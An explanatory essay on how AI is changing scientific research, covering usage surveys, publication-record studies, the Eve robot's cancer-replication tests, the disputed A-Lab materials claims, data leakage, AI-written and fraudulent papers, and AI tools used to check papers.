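In September 2026 Google published *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI is changing scientific work as a whole. It combines about 15m anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of over 600 scientists. The researchers used software to filter the interactions down to scientific work, then sorted all three sources by the same list of research tasks. Fifteen of the 18 authors are affiliated with Google or Google DeepMind, and the other three with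 MIT FutureTech, a research group.

Nearly half the scientists said they used AI every day. They used language models mostly for general analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions, classification and generating data in their own fields. On average they reported saving just under seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research.

Those hours are the scientists' own estimates, and some of them go to checking the AI's output. Hall reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it on such checks. Someone in that group who saved seven hours would have less than five and a quarter left. Hall also noted that the 637 scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

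The survey fits the arithmetic quite well. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. The study can't settle whether these backlogs contain better ideas to choose from or are full of plausible ones that will fail. Mihai Codreanu, who co-led it, told Gamble for *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026) that the team had not looked specifically at the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected many were worth considering.

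OpenAI followed in November with a study of its own users. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. All three authors have ties to OpenAI. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. Of the scientists who answered OpenAI's survey, 98% expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

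The 251 scientists surveyed estimated that ChatGPT nearly doubled the speed at which they completed research tasks, according to *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许悦, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study. This can be consistent with saving seven hours a week, since someone who does 14 hours' worth of tasks at double speed saves seven hours. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville doubted the estimates because people are bad at judging their own productivity and AI enthusiasts are even worse at it. The obvious test would be to time matched groups of scientists working with and without AI, but neither company did this.

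These surveys are hard to reconcile with the leader's view that the main barrier was whether scientists were willing and able to use AI. In Google's survey, which covered Britain and America, only about 7% used it rarely or never. Even allowing for a sample that leans towards enthusiasts, reluctance no longer looks like the main obstacle to research in those countries. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and can be prohibitively expensive. Training scientists to use AI will not solve either problem, so the leader's request for public money for laboratory robotics has held up better than its view of the main barrier.

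### More papers, fewer topics

Publication records don't rely on self-reporting, though they have other problems. *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026) covers 41.3m papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. Hao, Xu and colleagues trained a language model to identify papers that had used AI from their titles and abstracts, and checked its classifications against those of human experts. The model identified 310,957 such papers, 0.75% of the total.

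Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers a year than those who did not, and received 4.84 times more citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and later papers citing the same AI work were 22% less likely to cite one another. The researchers think AI draws scientists towards questions with plenty of data, where many work on the same popular problems without building on each other's results.

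To measure the range of topics, Hao and colleagues turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, this time a list of 768 numbers. In each field they took 1,000 AI papers at random, found the average position **c**, and measured the distance from it to the farthest paper:

KE = max ‖**p**ᵢ − **c**‖

KE stands for "knowledge extent", and **p**ᵢ is the position of paper i. They did the same for 1,000 papers that had not used AI, repeated the sampling 1,000 times, and compared the medians. A single outlier can inflate this measure, but a second measure, of how evenly papers spread across topics, also showed AI research to be more concentrated.

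None of this proves that AI makes scientists more productive. Publishing more papers doesn't necessarily mean making more discoveries, and well-funded and ambitious researchers may both publish more and adopt AI sooner. At least in their analysis of careers, Hao and colleagues also classed people as AI scientists if they had published any paper that used AI, which gave prolific scientists more chances to qualify. The advantage remained when the researchers compared scientists with similar early careers, which strengthens the case that AI helped, but they acknowledge that they "cannot fully identify the causal linkage".

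The narrowing is also easy to overstate. Hao and colleagues found that AI papers covered 4.63% less ground than other papers. They did not show that science as a whole had narrowed by that much, which would require AI work to have displaced more varied research. Most of their data predates ChatGPT, and the most common methods include older pattern-finding techniques. They found a similar pattern in the period since 2023 but call that analysis preliminary. In Google's survey, about half the scientists said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, which is some evidence of narrowing with newer tools, though most also reported broader research agendas.

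*Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) uses an economic model to explain how AI could narrow research at first and widen it later. Modest AI makes familiar areas easier to work in, so scientists stay there. They pursue more novel work only when AI becomes capable enough. Even that might not speed up growth, because researchers who spread out explore each area less densely.

AlphaFold provides a better test of cause, because it predicted structures for proteins that had none, while other proteins already had structures from the laboratory. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, compared the two groups and found that basic research on proteins without earlier structures rose by 15–40% relative to research on the others. AI widened the search in this case, which is consistent with Hao's explanation. If scientists crowd into areas that are rich in data, a tool that supplies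 data where it was scarce should draw some of them out. The effect on speed is harder to see. Biologists are determining structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, and Hill and Stein found no evidence so far that early-stage drug development has shifted toward the proteins with newly predicted structures.

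## Does AI make research more reproducible or less?

Extra experiments and papers help only if other scientists can rely on the results, and often they can't. The Economist's essay treated this as an old problem in science, usually called the reproducibility crisis. Repeating someone else's experiment earns a scientist little credit, so few people do it, and those who try often fail. *An open investigation of the reproducibility of cancer biology research* (2014) reports that when the drug companies Bayer and Amgen tried to reproduce landmark findings in cancer and related fields, one succeeded 11% of the time and the other 25%. Neither company named the findings it had tested, so outsiders couldn't check the results.

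The essay suggested that robots might make research more reproducible. Robots have no careers to advance, so their owners can use them to repeat old work, publish failures as well as successes, and record every step. This makes experiments easier to repeat, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone has interpreted the results correctly.

### What Eve found

The essay's main evidence was a study with Eve, a robot scientist that Ross King's group built after Adam. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues (2022) ran text-mining software over 12,260 papers on breast cancer and extracted 35,925 statements that appeared to report a drug raising or lowering the activity of a gene. They couldn't test them all, so they kept the 74 in which the gene matters in breast cancer and the drug was a cancer drug or dietary supplement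 they could easily buy.

Eve then treated two standard lines of breast-cancer cells, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231, with the drugs for 24 hours and measured how active the genes were. Two teams ran slightly different versions of the experiment, months apart in the same laboratory. For each drug and gene, they counted how many measurements rose and how many fell. If a drug does nothing, a rise and a fall are equally likely, so the chance that six out of six measurements move the same way is 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. The researchers treated anything under 5% as statistically significant.

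The Economist wrote that Eve had reproduced 43 of the 74 statements. The researchers called those 43 *repeatable*, which is a much weaker claim. A result is repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under the same conditions, reproducible if another team gets it under similar conditions, and robust if it holds under a wide range of conditions. Roper and colleagues turned these ideas into rules that a robot could apply:

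| Label | What Eve had to find | Statements |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatable | A significant change in the gene's activity, found by either team in either cell line | 43 |
| Reproducible | A change in the direction the original paper reported, in the same cell line | 6 |
| Robust | A change in the reported direction, in a different cell line | 16 |

Only the last two rows compare Eve's results with the published ones. Together they contain 22 statements, or 21 if a statement that appears in both is counted once. So Eve backed up a little under 30% of the 74 statements. The essay implied 58%, or 43 of the 74, which suggests that most of these findings hold up, when in fact Eve failed to confirm most of them. The University of Cambridge's press release correctly said "less than one third" in its headline. But the release, as reposted by Price (2022) in *‘Robot Scientist’ Eve Finds That Less Than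 One Third of Scientific Results*, describes the 74 statements as 74 papers, although several of them came from the same paper.

The 43 include results that contradict the original papers. One paper had reported that resveratrol, a plant compound sold as a supplement, raises the activity of PTEN, a gene that suppresses tumours. In Eve's tests, resveratrol lowered PTEN activity in both cell lines. Where the comparison is clear, Eve's results agree with the published direction for 21 pairs of drug and gene and contradict it for 13. Coin tosses would give about 17 of each, so the agreement is not convincingly better than chance. Each statement also had up to four chances to count as repeatable, because there were two teams and two cell lines. At a 5% threshold, luck alone could be expected to produce as many as 14 "repeatable" results.

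These results don't show that 70% of the literature is wrong, because cells with the same name change over time and differ between laboratories, Eve didn't use the original method, and the researchers accept that some of their own results may be mistaken. In three of the "robust" cases, the original paper had used MCF7 cells but Eve found the effect only in the other cell line, which is weak support for what the paper said about MCF7.

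The study is better evidence that robots can make replication cheap. Roper and colleagues estimated that testing the remaining statements would take five years and about $10m, or $278 each. A project that reproduced cancer studies by hand had cost $52,574 per completed paper. This comparison overstates the robot's savings, as the team recognised, because the manual project repeated each paper's main experiments and corresponded with its authors, while Eve tested one simple claim at a time. Eve's 74 tests took about 18 months, with people doing part of the work. Finishing the rest in five years would mean working roughly 145 times as fast. The team called this straightforward engineering, which seems optimistic.

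### The A-Lab's new materials

Two months after The Economist's articles, Nature published *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported that the A-Lab, the automated laboratory in Berkeley, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The A-Lab's software proposed recipes based on published ones, and robots mixed and heated the powders. An instrument then fired X-rays at the product and recorded the pattern in which they scattered, which depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models compared this pattern with the one expected from the target. If the target made up less than half of the product, the software tried another recipe.

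Robert Palgrave, the chemist who concluded that none of the materials was new, raised his objections within days. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full analysis, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They were impressed by the robotics but not by the chemistry. Their main complaint was about disorder, where different elements are scattered at random over the same set of positions in a crystal, as sodium and potassium are when table salt and potassium chloride are mixed in a single crystal. The database that supplied the A-Lab's targets contained only ordered compounds, where each element has its own positions, so a known, disordered compound can look like a new, ordered one. Leeman and colleagues thought this was likely for two-thirds of the claimed successes.

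They also found that the software had fitted some of the X-ray patterns poorly, and that a mixture of known compounds explained others better than the proposed new material did. The underlying mistake was to check only whether a new material fitted the data. Anyone who claims a new material also has to rule out the many known ones.

Gerbrand Ceder, who helped lead the A-Lab team, replied in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he had "no doubt" that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the robotics, but it doesn't help much with the claim to have found new materials, since that depends on the analysis.

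Nature published the team's *Author Correction* (2026) more than two years after the paper. Szymanski and colleagues explained that "novel" was meant to indicate materials new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand and concluded that the A-Lab had made 36 compounds, with four more inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that they had mistakenly included in the training data. The title is now *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, and the text says that other researchers had already reported the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. A one-line summary on the PubMed Central copy still contains the phrase "41 novel compounds".

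The team gave up its most important claim but stood by most of its reported successes. The two sides can disagree about the same sample because the A-Lab counts a target as made even if its atoms are partly disordered. Leeman and colleagues consider the disordered version to be, in many cases, a compound that chemists already had.

The episode supports one part of the essay's case for robots. Outsiders could find the errors because the team had published its X-ray data, and good records make such checks easier. But software that misreads a pattern will misread it the same way every time, so repeating the experiment in the same laboratory won't reveal the mistake.

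People have to catch such errors, and automation may make them worse at it. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) apply an argument Lisanne Bainbridge made about automation in 1983. Machines take over routine work and leave people to deal with rare failures, but people learn to recognise failures by doing the routine work. A young chemist who has never fitted an X-ray pattern by hand is poorly prepared to notice a bad fit. The argument is plausible, but the article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure any loss of skill.

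### Data leakage

The 2023 articles do not mention data leakage, a common error in research that uses machine learning. Researchers normally train a model on one set of data and test it on another. Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into the training, so the model does better on the test than it would on new cases.

Suppose researchers train a model to spot diseased lungs in X-rays and test it on 100 images, half of them healthy. By mistake, 30 of those images were also in the training data. If the model has memorised those 30 and guesses at random on the other 70, it will get about 65 right. The researchers may think the model is somewhat useful for diagnosis, even though it has learned nothing that would help it diagnose a new patient.

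Rerunning the study won't expose the leak, because another team using the same code and data will get the same inflated score. The US National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and methods, so a leaked result can be reproducible. To detect the leak, researchers have to test the model on new data or work out how the old data were divided.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, collect cases of leakage that researchers have found in their own fields. In 2023 they counted 294 affected papers in 17 fields, and by 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The counts don't measure the share of research affected, because they depend on where people have looked. Leakage can change a field's conclusions. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined studies of civil war in which complex models had seemed to predict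 conflict much better than older statistical methods. In one, the researchers had filled in missing values using the training and test data together. After Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models lost most of their advantage.

The A-Lab's dropped compound is a minor example of the same problem. One defence is to train a model on older data and test it on newer data, as Tshitoyan's team did. This is harder with a large language model, because outsiders rarely know everything it was trained on.

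### AI-written papers

Later coverage in The Economist paid more attention to how AI might damage the scientific record. *At least 10% of research may already be co-authored by AI* (2024) opens with a paper on battery technology that began "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The estimate in the headline came from Dmitry Kobak of the University of Tübingen and colleagues, who counted words in about 14m abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They projected each word's frequency in 2024 from earlier years, much as epidemiologists estimate excess deaths in a pandemic, and found that "delves" appeared about 25 times as often as expected.

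To estimate AI use from such words, let *p* be the share of abstracts that contain at least one word from a chosen set, and *q* the share you would expect without AI. If *p* is 30% and *q* is 20%, AI has probably altered at least *p* − *q*, or 10%, of the abstracts. The real share could be higher, because AI can rewrite an abstract without using any of the chosen words.

"Co-authored" is too strong, since the method detects AI-edited abstracts and can't show whether AI contributed to the research. The subheading's suggestion that the trend "might not be a bad thing" is reasonable. A chemist who writes English as a second language can use AI to describe a sound experiment more clearly without changing how reproducible it is.

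AI harms readers by making polished writing a less useful clue to a paper's quality. Kusumegi and colleagues (2025) studied preprints (papers posted online before peer review) from January 2018 to June 2024, including 1.2m from arXiv and 221,000 from bioRxiv. More complex prose went with a better chance of journal publication among papers written without AI, but a worse chance among those that showed signs of AI. Because polished writing took effort, busy editors could use it as a rough and fallible guide to careful work. Now they have to look at the substance sooner, while more papers arrive.

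Some authors use AI to deceive. In the film on Mishcon de Reya's website, The Economist's science editor, Alok Jha, says that experts have identified over a thousand papers from different laboratories with seemingly identical AI-generated images. Other papers contain bizarre phrases, such as "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". These phrases are a sign that software has swapped words for synonyms to get copied text past plagiarism checks. Fraudsters were using such software before ChatGPT existed.

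### The growth of fraud

The Economist returned to fraud after Richardson and colleagues (2025) published a study that August. According to The world this wiki's *Scientific Fraud*, a machine-written digest of the magazine's articles, the magazine reported that the number of scientific papers doubles about every 15 years, but the number of suspected fakes has doubled every 1.5 years since 2010. At those rates, the number of papers would have grown by about 60% between 2010 and 2020, and the number of fakes about a hundredfold. This growth in fakes began before ChatGPT came out in 2022, so ChatGPT can't have started it.

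The magazine mostly blames people. Companies called paper mills produce fake papers, "often with the help of AI", and sell places on the list of authors. The New York Times (2025) put the price at hundreds to thousands of dollars. Universities and funders reward scientists for publishing a lot, and some journals earn more the more they publish. Some editors are also complicit. At the journal PLOS ONE, the researchers identified 45 editors who handled 1.3% of the papers but 30.2% of those later retracted.

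Journals are slow to retract fraudulent papers. Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* reports that researchers using data through 2020 found publishers had retracted only 28.7% of suspected paper-mill products. AI probably makes the problem worse by making convincing fakes cheaper to write, but fraud would be profitable without it.

### AI as a checker

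AI can also help catch fake papers. Koyama (2026), in *The New Age of Academic Fraud*, describes a submission to the journal Explorations in Economic History about textile factories and votes for the radical left in the Ottoman elections of 1918. It had a sensible question and a plausible method, and Koyama was about to send it to referees. Then his own knowledge made him wonder whether there had been any Ottoman elections in 1918, and he asked Claude to look. Claude quickly pointed out that every regression controlled for distance to Petrograd and Moscow. The paper was really about the Russian election of 1917, with the setting changed.

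Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) quotes a report that several of the top five economics journals are experimenting with Refine, an AI tool that searches papers for errors. Ben Golub, one of its creators, said it found problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals had already reviewed. That would be a striking failure of peer review if the problems were serious, but the report doesn't separate fatal errors from minor ones or give Refine's false alarm rate. Golub also has an interest in the tool.

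Checking a paper is also different from replicating it. Refine can spot an equation that doesn't follow, and Claude could catch the Ottoman paper because historians know when the elections were. But if a paper mill invents believable measurements of a gene in breast-cancer cells, the text may show no sign of it, and somebody would have to grow the cells and measure the gene, as Eve did.
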